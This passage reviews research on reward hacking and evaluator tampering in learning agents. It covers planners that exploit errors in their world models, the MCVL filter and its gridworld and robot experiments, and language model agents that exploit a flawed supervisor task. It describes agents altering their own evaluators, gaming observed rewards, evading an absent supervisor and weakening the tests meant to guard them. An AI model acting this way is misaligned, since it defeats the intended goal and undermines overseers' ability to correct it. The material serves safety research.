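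Even a loss that doesn't grow with time can therefore be most of what the agent could have gained. To lower the limit for beliefs to about 2, every probability would have to be within 0.0001 of the truth.

Random errors do less harm, but they don't cancel out. This is partly because the agent chooses the path with the highest estimated value, and upward errors make an estimate more likely to be the highest. Tětek and colleagues also considered agents whose errors are equally likely to be upward or downward. With errors of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the expected loss in their examples is 0.5 for errors in utility and about 11 for errors in beliefs.

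### Average error and largest error

The limits for utility and beliefs hold only if the error is at most ε in every history, including those the agent will never encounter. Training, however, usually minimises the average error on the available data. A reward model could be exactly right in 9,999 of 10,000 equally common situations and wrong by 0.9 in the other. Its average error would be 0.00009, but the ε in the formula would be 0.9. With γ = 0.99, the utility limit would be 180, which guarantees nothing because it is more than the agent could lose.

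A planner may seek out situations where its learned model is wrong, so errors there can matter even if the agent would rarely meet those situations by chance. Futures in which the agent has altered its own evaluator are probably rare in the training data, so the model's average error is a poor guide to its error in them.

One such error can reverse the warehouse robot's decision. With γ = 0.9, the realistic robot refused to alter its evaluator because it valued the altered future at 1 and the unaltered one at 6. Suppose its learned models predict 0.7 a step for the altered future instead of the correct 0.1. The robot then values that future at 7 and makes the change, but it receives only 1, which is 5 less than it would have received by leaving the evaluator alone.

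Either the world model or the reward model could cause the mistake. The world model might wrongly predict that the altered robot will sort parcels faster. Or it might correctly predict an idle robot, and the reward model might overrate an idle warehouse because its training data included no idle warehouses. Theorem 16 doesn't prevent the change in either case, because the change is an improvement by the planner's own estimates. The utility limit doesn't rule it out either, because an error of 0.6 gives a limit of 12, which is above the maximum value of 10.

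Underestimates do a different kind of harm, because they can make the robot refuse useful upgrades. If an upgrade is worth 0.7 a step and the robot estimates 0.5, it refuses the upgrade and keeps earning 0.6. It can reconsider later with better estimates, but after a harmful change it would reconsider using the new evaluator.

The risk also grows with the number of changes that the planner considers. Suppose that every harmful change has a true value of 0.1 a step, and that the robot's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. The estimate for any one change has a 0.6 per cent chance of exceeding 0.6, the value of leaving the evaluator alone and sorting parcels. The chance that at least one estimate exceeds 0.6 is 46 per cent with 100 harmful changes and 99.8 per cent with 1,000.

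Researchers have studied the same effect in language models. In *best-of-n sampling*, a model generates n answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. According to *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), the resulting loss in true quality can grow in proportion to the reward model's typical error times the square root of n. Generating 100 times as many answers can therefore multiply the loss by ten, even though the reward model's typical error stays the same.

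*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) objects to average squared error as the measure of accuracy, because doubling every score would change that error but not which answer scores highest. If the reward model ranks pairs of answers almost as the true reward would, best-of-n sampling is optimal. But the paper agrees that a large n can still make it select answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Similarly, a planner that ranks ordinary plans well could misrank the few that alter its reward model.

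*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the common defence of penalising a language model for moving too far from a reference model. A planner could similarly stay close to familiar behaviour. This would protect it from many futures whose value it overestimates, but would also discourage unfamiliar changes that were real improvements.

### When longer planning makes plans worse

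In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often planners exploit errors in their world models. They studied released world models that predict future image features instead of pixels. The planner receives a picture of the goal and looks for actions whose predicted result is close to it.

The main planning method in the study, the cross-entropy method, samples 300 action sequences in each round, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, and samples the next round from a distribution fitted to those 30. Tian and colleagues carried out the current plan after every round to see whether it reached the goal.

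On a task called Wall, where the agent has to go through a door between two rooms, 56 per cent of plans succeeded after 11 rounds of search, 39 per cent after 30, and 28 per cent after 60. The predicted results kept improving throughout the standard 30 rounds. Longer searches had replaced good plans with worse ones that had better predicted results.

Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8 per cent.

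Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a systematic error in the training data, in which the recorded positions showed the agent moving only half as far as it moved in the images. The model learned both versions, and its error on held-out data looked normal, but the planner found oversized actions that exploited the discrepancy. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, success rose to 82 per cent.

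Tian and colleagues tried several scores for telling failed plans from successful ones, including how far the predicted final state was from the training data. On Wall, the scores that used only the model's predictions did little better than guessing. The planner had selected plans whose predicted final states looked realistic.

Tian and colleagues had more success with a different kind of check. They trained a second network to infer the agent's total movement between two successive predicted states, then penalised plans whose actions didn't match that movement. This raised success on Wall from 39 to 76 per cent without retraining the world model. The more familiar remedy of penalising disagreement among five world models raised it to 61 per cent. Checks like these could make a realistic planner more reliable, but they don't limit the largest error.

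Replanning also helped. The standard planner succeeded 88 per cent of the time on Wall when each search stopped after ten rounds and the agent could make a second plan from wherever the first had left it. Replanning can let a navigating robot recover from a bad plan, but a robot whose first bad plan altered its evaluator would replan using the altered version.

The errors in this study were in the world models, and the agents could not modify themselves. Tian and colleagues expect the same behaviour wherever a planner optimises against a learned model, including a reward model. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) similarly argues that the problem doesn't depend on a particular search method. Any optimiser can concentrate on actions that the model's errors make look better than they are, even if such errors are rare in the data.

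*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes retraining the world model on the action sequences the planner produces. For changes to the evaluator, this would mean collecting records of harmful changes, as the developers of the MuZero robot did with the maintenance switch.

### Impossible targets

Some planners first generate a target state and then plan how to reach it. *Identifying and Addressing Delusions for Target-Directed Decision Making* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the target state is impossible. In its agents, a *generator* proposes target states, and an *estimator* predicts how useful each one is and how easy it is to reach.

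Zhao and colleagues built a grid game in which the agent must collect a sword and a shield before it reaches a monster. Squares of lava end the game. The agent can't put the sword or the shield back, so some states become unreachable during play. The generator can therefore mistakenly propose a state that the agent could never reach, such as standing on a square surrounded by lava, or one that it can no longer reach, such as having no sword after picking one up.

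In one set of experiments, about 3 per cent of the proposed targets could never be reached and about 5 per cent could no longer be reached. At these rates, a planner considering 20 independent proposals would have an 81 per cent chance of encountering at least one bad target. Bad targets would do no harm if the estimator rejected them, but its training often left it unable to do so. A common training method takes a state the agent reached and relabels it as the original target. An estimator trained only in this way gets no examples of unreachable targets, so it can rate an impossible state as a shortcut to the goal, and the agent then tries to reach it.

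To fix this, Zhao and colleagues trained an evaluator of targets on examples it would otherwise have missed, including targets that the generator had made up and states that the agent had visited in other episodes of the same task. They trained agents on 50 versions of the sword-and-shield game and tested them on new ones. Agents with the improved evaluator chose impossible targets less often and performed better on the new versions. The same approach also helped Dyna, an older method that learns from imagined steps.

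Zhao and colleagues list MuZero among the methods that could suffer from impossible predicted states, but didn't test it. A realistic planner could make a similar mistake about itself. For example, it might imagine an upgraded version of itself that sorts parcels perfectly, then choose a change that can't produce it. Learning which states are unreachable would help with that mistake, but not with a switch that actually alters the evaluator, because the altered state is reachable and the planner is wrong about how good it will be.

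### Changes that damage later learning

A planner can also lose its ability to learn while its utility function stays intact. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) considers a learner that may change its own design whenever it can prove that the change immediately increases its utility. The Gödel machine also requires a proof, but of an increase in its total expected future utility.

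One of their examples is a learner that separates two kinds of data point with a polynomial curve. It may raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever this increases its utility. A higher degree lets it fit its existing data at least as well. But a polynomial of degree 9 in one variable can perfectly separate any ten distinct points, whatever their labels, so a perfect fit to ten points is no evidence that the learner has found a real pattern.

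The *VC dimension* of a family of rules is the largest number of points for which the family can produce every possible labelling. In this example it is the degree plus one. Wang and colleagues prove that learning remains possible, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the family of all rules the learner could reach by changing itself has a finite VC dimension (Theorem 1). Limiting each new version separately isn't enough, because the combined family could still have an infinite VC dimension.

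Their result that self-improvement can destroy learning (Proposition 6) needs the stronger assumption that the utility function directly rewards a higher VC dimension. The learner must also always be able to raise its VC dimension without fitting its current data worse. Without such a reward, the learner may still cross the boundary, but the proof doesn't show that it must.

As a safeguard, Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it reduces the error on separate validation data by a set margin and the new rules belong to a family whose VC dimension the designers limited in advance. With high probability, each accepted change then reduces the true error by at least τ. If the true error starts at 0.30, the lowest possible error is 0.10, and τ is 0.02, the learner can accept at most ten changes.

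A learner that gains utility from changes the safeguard tests would block has an incentive to weaken those tests. Wang and colleagues say that designers would have to make the tests unchangeable, enforce them from outside or guard them with further tests, but don't claim to have solved this problem.

The theorems of Wang and colleagues also assume a learner that receives independent examples from a fixed source. The theorems don't apply directly to a planner, because it chooses what it will observe and changes its surroundings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often learn well even when worst-case bounds of this kind give no guarantee.

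If a realistic planner correctly predicted that a change would make it learn badly, it would count the resulting mistakes against the change. But it could accept the change for the immediate gain if it planned only a few steps ahead or relied on a value function trained without examples of such damage.

### The assumptions of the preservation theorem

Everitt and colleagues (2016) calculate expected utility from the agent's own beliefs, so Theorem 16 could hold even for an agent that was badly wrong about the world. A guarantee of good results in practice would also require the agent's utility function and beliefs to be accurate, so the table includes both conditions.

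| Assumption | How a learned agent breaks it | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts with an optimal policy | It searches briefly and uses approximate values | Weakens: the expected loss is small at the first step but can become total later |
| It foresees how a change would affect its behaviour | Its data contain no similar changes | Fails for unfamiliar changes |
| It scores the future with its present utility function | A retrained evaluator may supply part of its value estimates, as in MuZero | Fails if the retrained evaluator's estimates are inflated enough |
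| Its utility function is accurate (needed for good results in practice) | Training limits average error, not the largest error | Weakens if the error is small in every history; otherwise fails |
| Its beliefs are accurate (needed for good results in practice) | Prediction errors build up, and planning favours overestimated futures | Weakens if the error is tiny in every history; otherwise fails |
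| It gives every possible observation a probability above zero | Its world model may rule out events that can happen | Weakens: the agent may behave badly after those events |
| Utilities and predictions don't depend on its changes to itself | People or programs may inspect its parameters and respond | Fails if the response makes a harmful change worthwhile, as with the bribes in Holtman's simulations |
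| All changes come from its own choices | Routine training and developers also change its parameters | Fails for these changes, which the theorem doesn't cover |

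## Experiments with an agent that forecasts the effects of its own learning

Theorem 16 doesn't cover routine training, because that changes an agent's evaluator whether or not the agent would have chosen the change. Opryshko and colleagues built an agent that can choose whether to learn from an experience, using a method called Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL). When an experience brings a surprising reward, the agent forecasts how learning from it would change its behaviour. It scores the changed behaviour with its present evaluator and discards the experience if the score falls.

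### How the filter works

MCVL is a filter around an ordinary learning algorithm. For tasks with a short list of possible actions, Opryshko and colleagues used DDQN, a form of Q-learning with neural networks. For simulated robots, whose motors accept any force within a range, they used TD3, which trains one network to choose actions and others to estimate their value. Both algorithms are off-policy and learn from a *replay buffer*, a store of past transitions. The filter decides which new transitions enter the buffer:

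1. The agent acts as DDQN or TD3 would and records the new transition.
2. It compares the reward it observed with the reward that its reward model predicted. If the two are close, the transition enters the buffer without a check.
3. If they differ by more than a set threshold, the agent copies its networks twice and gives both copies the same amount of training on the buffer. One copy also trains on the new transition, which appears in every batch of its data.
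4. The agent freezes its present evaluator, runs the policies of both copies from the same starting states, and scores the results.
5. If the copy that trained on the new transition scores at least as high as the other copy, the transition enters the buffer. Otherwise the agent discards it and restarts the episode.
6. The agent then does a normal training step on data from the buffer, which updates its value function and its reward model.

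Let $\tilde\pi^{+}$ be the policy of the copy that trained on the new transition, and $\tilde\pi^{0}$ the policy of the copy that didn't. The agent keeps the transition if and only if

$$\hat J(\tilde\pi^{+}) \ge \hat J(\tilde\pi^{0})$$

Here Ĵ is the average over k simulated runs, each scored in the same way as an n-step plan.

Suppose the warehouse robot uses MCVL and puts a photograph of full bins in front of its camera for the first time. Its reward model predicts a reward of 0.1 for that step, but the robot receives 1, and the difference triggers a check. A copy of the robot trained on this record learns to hold up the photograph all day. The current reward model scores that behaviour at 0.1 a step, or 1 in total with γ = 0.9. A copy trained without the record keeps sorting parcels and scores 6, so the robot discards the record.

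A tie counts in favour of learning. Hibbard's rule for ties would have discarded any surprising experience that left the score where it was.

The threshold in step 2 saves a lot of computation, because each check takes 10,000 training updates and 1,200 simulated steps with the default gridworld settings.

### Judging updates instead of planning actions

MCVL applies the realistic planner's rule to training data and uses DDQN or TD3, both model-free, to choose actions. The method doesn't prevent the robot from holding up the photograph in the first place. After discarding the record, the robot may hold up the photograph again by chance, which would lead to another check. It also doesn't plan to avoid a supervisor or guard its evaluator.

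The filter checks only changes that come through the replay buffer. If the robot could write directly to the memory that holds its reward model, the change would take effect before the filter had anything to check. None of the paper's tasks allows this. In each, the agent can collect a misleading reward or observation from outside, and its evaluator changes only if it later trains on that data.

The experiments therefore test whether a learned, imperfect evaluator can recognise a harmful update in advance. They do not show whether a planner would act to cause or prevent such an update.

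### Box Moving

Opryshko and colleagues designed a small task, Box Moving, to make the filter's decisions easy to follow. The agent moves up and down a corridor in which some squares have arrows. Stepping on an arrow pushes a box in that arrow's direction, and the box jumps back to the centre when it reaches the top. The designers want the agent to keep pushing the box up, which it can do by stepping back and forth between two up-arrows.

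The task has three versions. The Safe version has no extra reward. In the Full version, a faulty reward system gives a reward of +5 whenever the agent presses the square at the bottom of the corridor. To press it repeatedly, the agent has to step on down-arrows, which push the box the wrong way. In the No-Hack version, the +5 is on the top square, where collecting it doesn't interfere with pushing the box up.

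The agent trains for 1,000 steps in the Safe version, then moves to the Full version. Plain DDQN soon finds the bottom square, and its observed return climbs while its true performance collapses. With MCVL, the first press brings far more reward than the reward model predicted, so the agent runs a check. After 500 updates, the copy that trained on the press has learned to keep returning to the bottom square. The current evaluator was never trained on a reward there, so it gives this copy no credit for the +5 and a low score for the movement of the box. The other copy stays on the up-arrows and scores higher, so the agent discards the press.

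An agent that refused to learn from any surprising reward would also pass this test, but the No-Hack version shows that MCVL is more selective. The +5 on the top square is just as surprising and triggers the same check, but the copy that learns to collect it still pushes the box up. Its score doesn't fall, so the transition enters the buffer and the reward model learns to predict the +5. MCVL rejected no transitions in this version and learned the optimal policy. The filter thus lets an agent acquire a new reward as long as pursuing it doesn't interfere with what the agent already values.

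### Seven tasks

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds and on three robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They took the gridworlds Absent Supervisor and Tomato Watering from the collection by Leike and colleagues, and based Rocks and Diamonds on the grid from the 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues.

| Task | What the designers want | What the agent can exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Push the box up | A square that pays +5 and leads the agent to push the box down |
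| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a punishment square | The observed penalty for crossing depends on a supervisor, who is there half the time |
| Tomato Watering | Water tomatoes as they dry out | A bucket that makes every square look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Bring diamonds, not rocks, to the goal area | A switch that changes the observed reward for rocks from −1 to +10 |
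| Reacher | Move the tip of a robot arm to a target | A bonus of 50 for keeping the tip in one small region for 15 steps |
| Ant | Walk forward | A simulated sensor fault that pays ten times the contact force when the robot moves fast and hits the ground hard |
| HalfCheetah | Run forward | A simulated sensor fault that pays a bonus for running fast with the front tip close to the ground |

Before the test, the agent needs data that contain no exploitation. For each gridworld, the experimenters built a Safe version without the flaw, because random exploration would have found the flaw quickly. For the robots, they recorded random movements in the flawed task, since these were unlikely to trigger the bonus. In Reacher, for example, TD3 discovered the bonus only when the target happened to lie inside the bonus region.

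MCVL had three competitors, which all started with the same pretrained networks and the same data:

- the *base learner*, which is DDQN or TD3 without the filter
- the *oracle*, which is the same algorithm trained on the intended reward that MCVL never sees
- the *frozen policy*, which stops learning after pretraining

Each method ran with ten random seeds per task. The base learners' true performance fell because of the flaws, while MCVL finished close to the oracle on all seven tasks. In HalfCheetah, its average was slightly lower than the oracle's, but the difference was within the margin of error. The frozen policy did much worse than the oracle on the robot tasks, so the agents still had a lot to learn after pretraining.

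In Box Moving, Absent Supervisor and Tomato Watering, MCVL reached good performance sooner than the oracle. Opryshko and colleagues suspect that discarding transitions that would have caused large changes in behaviour made early learning easier.

Ant is a less clear case of reward hacking than the others, because the faulty reward harmed the agent's learning more than the agent exploited it. The unfiltered TD3 agent ended with a lower return than the oracle, even though only TD3 could receive the bonus, probably because seeking hard impacts made its gait unstable.

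The paper also examines a common alternative, which is to penalise an agent for behaving differently from a trusted policy. This can fail because no penalty is both small enough to allow the oracle policy and large enough to deter hacking. Suppose the oracle policy earns an observed return 10 higher than the frozen policy and differs from it by 2 units. The penalty must then be below 5 per unit, or the agent will stay with the frozen policy. But if the hacking policy earns 60 more than the oracle policy and differs from the frozen policy by 3 more units than the oracle policy does, the penalty must be above 20 per unit to deter hacking.

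Opryshko and colleagues looked for a workable penalty in each of ten runs per gridworld, using two measures of difference and two ways of turning learned values into a policy. They never found one in Rocks and Diamonds. Depending on the method, they found one in 0 to 60 per cent of runs in Box Moving and 40 to 100 per cent in Absent Supervisor. They calculated these figures from existing policies and did not train agents with the penalty.

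### Changing parts of the method

In one variant of MCVL for Box Moving, the agent compared its policy before and after a single training update. This did not reliably prevent hacking, because one update hardly changes what the agent does. The policy shifts only after the value function has begun to assign higher value to the bottom square, and by then the reward model also rewards it. The agent therefore judges the change with an evaluator that the change has already altered, much as a hedonistic planner would. A forecast of 500 updates reveals the new behaviour while the current evaluator still reflects the clean data. With forecasts of intermediate length, the agent learned the hack more slowly, but they did not always prevent it.

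The agent needed surprisingly little pretraining to avoid the hack. Without any, it behaved like plain DDQN. After 100 steps of pretraining in the Safe version, some runs avoided the hack, and after 300 all of them did, although most had not yet learned the best policy even for the Safe version. An evaluator can apparently rank honest behaviour above hacking before the agent is good at the task.

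Another variant made no forecasts and discarded every transition with a surprising reward. It never reached the best performance, because it also threw away data that the agent could have used.

Opryshko and colleagues also tried keeping the rejected transitions and replacing their rewards with a large penalty, but this worked less well than discarding them. Every later copy learns from the penalised records to avoid the bottom square. When the agent presses the square again, the copy that trains on the new press doesn't learn to exploit it, so its score may not fall and the check can miss the danger.

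*Steering RL Training*, a comparison of defences for language models that learn to write code, reports the opposite result, that penalties reduced hacking more than screening out hacked answers did. That study used separate monitors to detect hacks, so penalties could not weaken detection as they do in MCVL. When the monitors were less accurate, however, penalties harmed the models' coding more than screening did.

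Early versions of MCVL failed in several ways. When the scoring runs were too short, a non-hacking policy that had to cross a few low-reward states could score below a hacking policy that stayed where it was. When the agent trained only one copy and compared it with its current policy, the copy sometimes scored higher only because it had trained for longer. In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent can't move a rock out of the goal area. Scoring both copies after a rock was there gave the same result every time, so the experimenters scored them from the start of the episode instead.

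### How much the forecasts add

Opryshko and colleagues measured how much the filter contributes by removing it. They froze the reward model at the end of pretraining and let the policy and value function keep learning from its predictions instead of the observed rewards. This simpler agent matched the oracle's true performance in five of the seven tasks, but not in Absent Supervisor or Tomato Watering.

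In most of the tasks, a reward model trained on clean data and then frozen was enough to keep the agent from pursuing the bonus. The forecasts made little difference to average performance in those tasks, though they may have prevented a few bad runs. In HalfCheetah, three of the ten runs with a frozen reward model finished below the worst oracle run, compared with one of the ten MCVL runs.

The Ant results give some reason to distrust the averages. The agents with a frozen reward model collected about 2.7 times as much observed return as the MCVL agents, so they were getting much more of the bonus. In one run, the policy exploited errors in the reward model, so its predicted return rose far above anything the robot could have achieved while its true performance collapsed.

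The results in Absent Supervisor are the strongest evidence for the filter. With a frozen reward model, nine of the ten runs ended below the worst oracle run, while MCVL stayed level with the oracle. The collapse doesn't quite fit the paper's own definition of reward hacking, although the paper calls it that, because reward hacking raises the observed return and here the observed return stayed low too. A supervisor was always present in the clean data, so the frozen reward model had probably learned the wrong rewards for episodes without one. MCVL can correct such errors because its reward model keeps learning from the transitions that pass the filter.

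Tomato Watering doesn't allow a fair comparison, because MCVL's filter used a special model of the tomatoes' true condition, and an agent without a filter has no component that could use such a model.

The case for forecasting is therefore strongest when an agent must keep learning what is rewarded after its clean data run out. If the reward model keeps learning without a filter, it learns the hack. Where designers can collect clean data that cover everything the agent will meet, freezing the reward model is simpler and takes less computation. The No-Hack version of Box Moving would have been a good place to compare MCVL with a frozen reward model, which could never learn that the +5 on the top square is worth collecting, but the published results for that version compare MCVL only with plain DDQN.

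### The safety bound

Opryshko and colleagues prove that the filter rejects any transition that would do enough harm, provided the evaluator is accurate enough. Let $J^*$ be the true expected return under the reward the designers intend, and suppose that the evaluator's score for each of the two policies is within ε of it. If training on the transition would lower the true return by more than 2ε, then

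$$\hat J(\tilde\pi^{+}) \le J^*(\tilde\pi^{+}) + \epsilon < J^*(\tilde\pi^{0}) - \epsilon \le \hat J(\tilde\pi^{0})$$

The copy that trained on the transition scores lower, so the agent rejects the transition. By the same reasoning, the agent never rejects a transition that would raise the true return by more than 2ε. The filter may decide wrongly when a transition would raise or lower the true return by less than that.

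The size of ε depends on the largest error of the reward model, $\epsilon_R$, and the largest error of the value function, $\epsilon_Q$:

$$\epsilon \le \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_R + \gamma^n \epsilon_Q$$

In Reacher, γ is 0.99 and each scoring run lasts 50 steps. Suppose that the reward model is never wrong by more than 0.05 and the value function never by more than 5. Then

$$\epsilon \le 39.5 \times 0.05 + 0.605 \times 5 \approx 1.97 + 3.03 = 5$$

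The filter is therefore certain to reject a transition only if it would lower the true return by more than about 10. A policy that earned 0.1 less true reward at every step forever would lose exactly 10, so the filter might accept it.

Longer scoring runs wouldn't help in this example, because an error of 0.05 a step also adds up to 5 over an infinite future. They help when the value function's largest error is above 5. If it were 20, the threshold would be about 28 with 50-step runs but about 10 with the 1,000-step runs that the experimenters used for Ant and HalfCheetah.

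Opryshko and colleagues expect the filter to do better than the bound suggests, because the same evaluator scores both copies and many of its errors should cancel. That is plausible when the copies visit similar states. But a copy that has learned a hack may spend most of its time in states the other copy never enters, and the evaluator's errors there would not cancel.

The bound also depends on the largest errors, which ordinary training doesn't limit. The proof of the formula for ε assumes that the scoring runs use the environment's true dynamics and are numerous enough to remove chance variation. It covers one decision at a time, so an agent could lose a little with each of many accepted transitions. An accepted hack would also make the reward model less accurate, which would raise the threshold for the next decision. If the filter works, it keeps the buffer clean, which helps keep the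 evaluator accurate. The guarantee doesn't apply to transitions whose rewards match the prediction, because they skip the check.

### A wrong starting point

MCVL can't detect flawed behavior that its evaluator already rates highly. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to keep collecting boosts instead of following the course. If the reward model has learned to rate boosts highly, MCVL's filter will accept experiences that lead to more of them.

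A planner can also preserve a bad first evaluator. If the clean data taught the warehouse robot to put parcels in the wrong bins, the robot would discard a supervisor's feedback about the right ones, just as the realistic planner refused a corrected evaluator.

MCVL is easier to correct than a realistic planner in one respect, because the agent doesn't choose its actions to protect its evaluator. Developers can therefore switch off the filter or add the feedback to the buffer themselves. None of the seven tasks tests correction by people. The version of Rocks and Diamonds in these experiments has a switch for tampering but no user who can correct the reward, so it can't show whether MCVL would avoid such a user, as the TI-considering agent does.

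### Dependence on the world model

To score the two copies, the agent has to predict what their policies would lead to. In the main experiments, it ran the policies in the real environment or an exact simulation, which few agents outside a laboratory could do. The experimenters tried a learned world model only in Box Moving, where they trained a small network on 50 episodes of random movement. MCVL still avoided the hack and matched the oracle.

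The world model only has to rank the two copies correctly, since both use it. MCVL may also be less exposed than a planner to the errors that Tian and colleagues found, because its copies learn mainly from recorded transitions and don't search the world model for actions that look good in it. It is unknown how well this would work with the camera images or complicated machinery of a real robot.

In Tomato Watering, every square looks like a watered tomato after the agent puts on the bucket. A world model that predicted these observations would give the hacking copy a high score, and the filter would accept the hack. For this environment, Opryshko and colleagues therefore supplied a model that tracked the tomatoes' real condition, and MCVL avoided the bucket only with this model. They compare the agent to a person in virtual reality who still knows where their body is. The result supports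 Hibbard's proposal to score the modelled state of the world instead of observations, but it doesn't show that an agent could learn such a model itself.

Small changes to a task could also make the evaluator less reliable. When the experimenters increased the number of supervisors in Absent Supervisor from one to ten, the filter missed more of the harmful transitions, although the change affected only what the agent saw. In this experiment, the reward model's predictions had drifted far from the true rewards. The filter also became less reliable when the experimenters removed two walls after pretraining, which opened a new path to the goal.

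On the robot tasks, the checks made the average training run 1.8 times as long in Reacher (from 75 to 135 minutes), 3.0 times as long in Ant (68 to 206) and 4.2 times as long in HalfCheetah (65 to 272). The increase depends mainly on how often a surprising reward triggers a check.

### Related work on filtering experience

By early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a reply to MCVL, an independent replication or a direct follow-up. However, researchers have been working on methods that use less compute to estimate how a single experience changes an agent.

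In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask how removing one record from one update would change the result of training. They use derivatives to follow the effect of a small change through all the later updates, instead of training a second agent. In Lunar Lander, they found records that looked harmful over a short period but improved the agent's behaviour in the long run. One-step forecasts failed in Box Moving for a similar reason, as the effect of an experience can take many updates to show.

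These estimates are too rough to replace MCVL's two copies. Their correlation with the effects that Liu and colleagues measured by retraining was 0.19 in Ant and 0.22 in HalfCheetah. That is better than the 0.06 and 0.14 of a simpler method, but still a weak basis for rejecting individual transitions. The estimates also measure whether a record helps the agent earn the reward it observes, so a record of successful tampering looks helpful. To serve MCVL's purpose, they would have to measure the record's effect on the present evaluator's score instead.

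*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) used estimates limited to the current round of training to filter out harmful records. Its agents matched ordinary training in 20 to 67 per cent fewer rounds. Removing only some of the records with harmful estimates often worked better than removing all of them, probably because the effects of separate records don't simply add up. MCVL could have a related problem, since it checks transitions one at a time and might accept several that are harmless alone but harmful together.

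Language models would make it harder to obtain clean data. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* ran several models on Absent Supervisor and Tomato Watering without training them on the tasks or describing the goal. In Absent Supervisor, all of them took the short path across the punishment square whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 28.1 but 13.4 by the hidden measure of what the designers wanted. When the researchers trained smaller models on the observed reward, the gap between the two measures widened. MCVL's robots could gather clean data in the flawed task because they moved at random at first and rarely found the flaw. A language model that exploits a flaw in its first episode would fill its starting data with the behaviour the filter is meant to catch.
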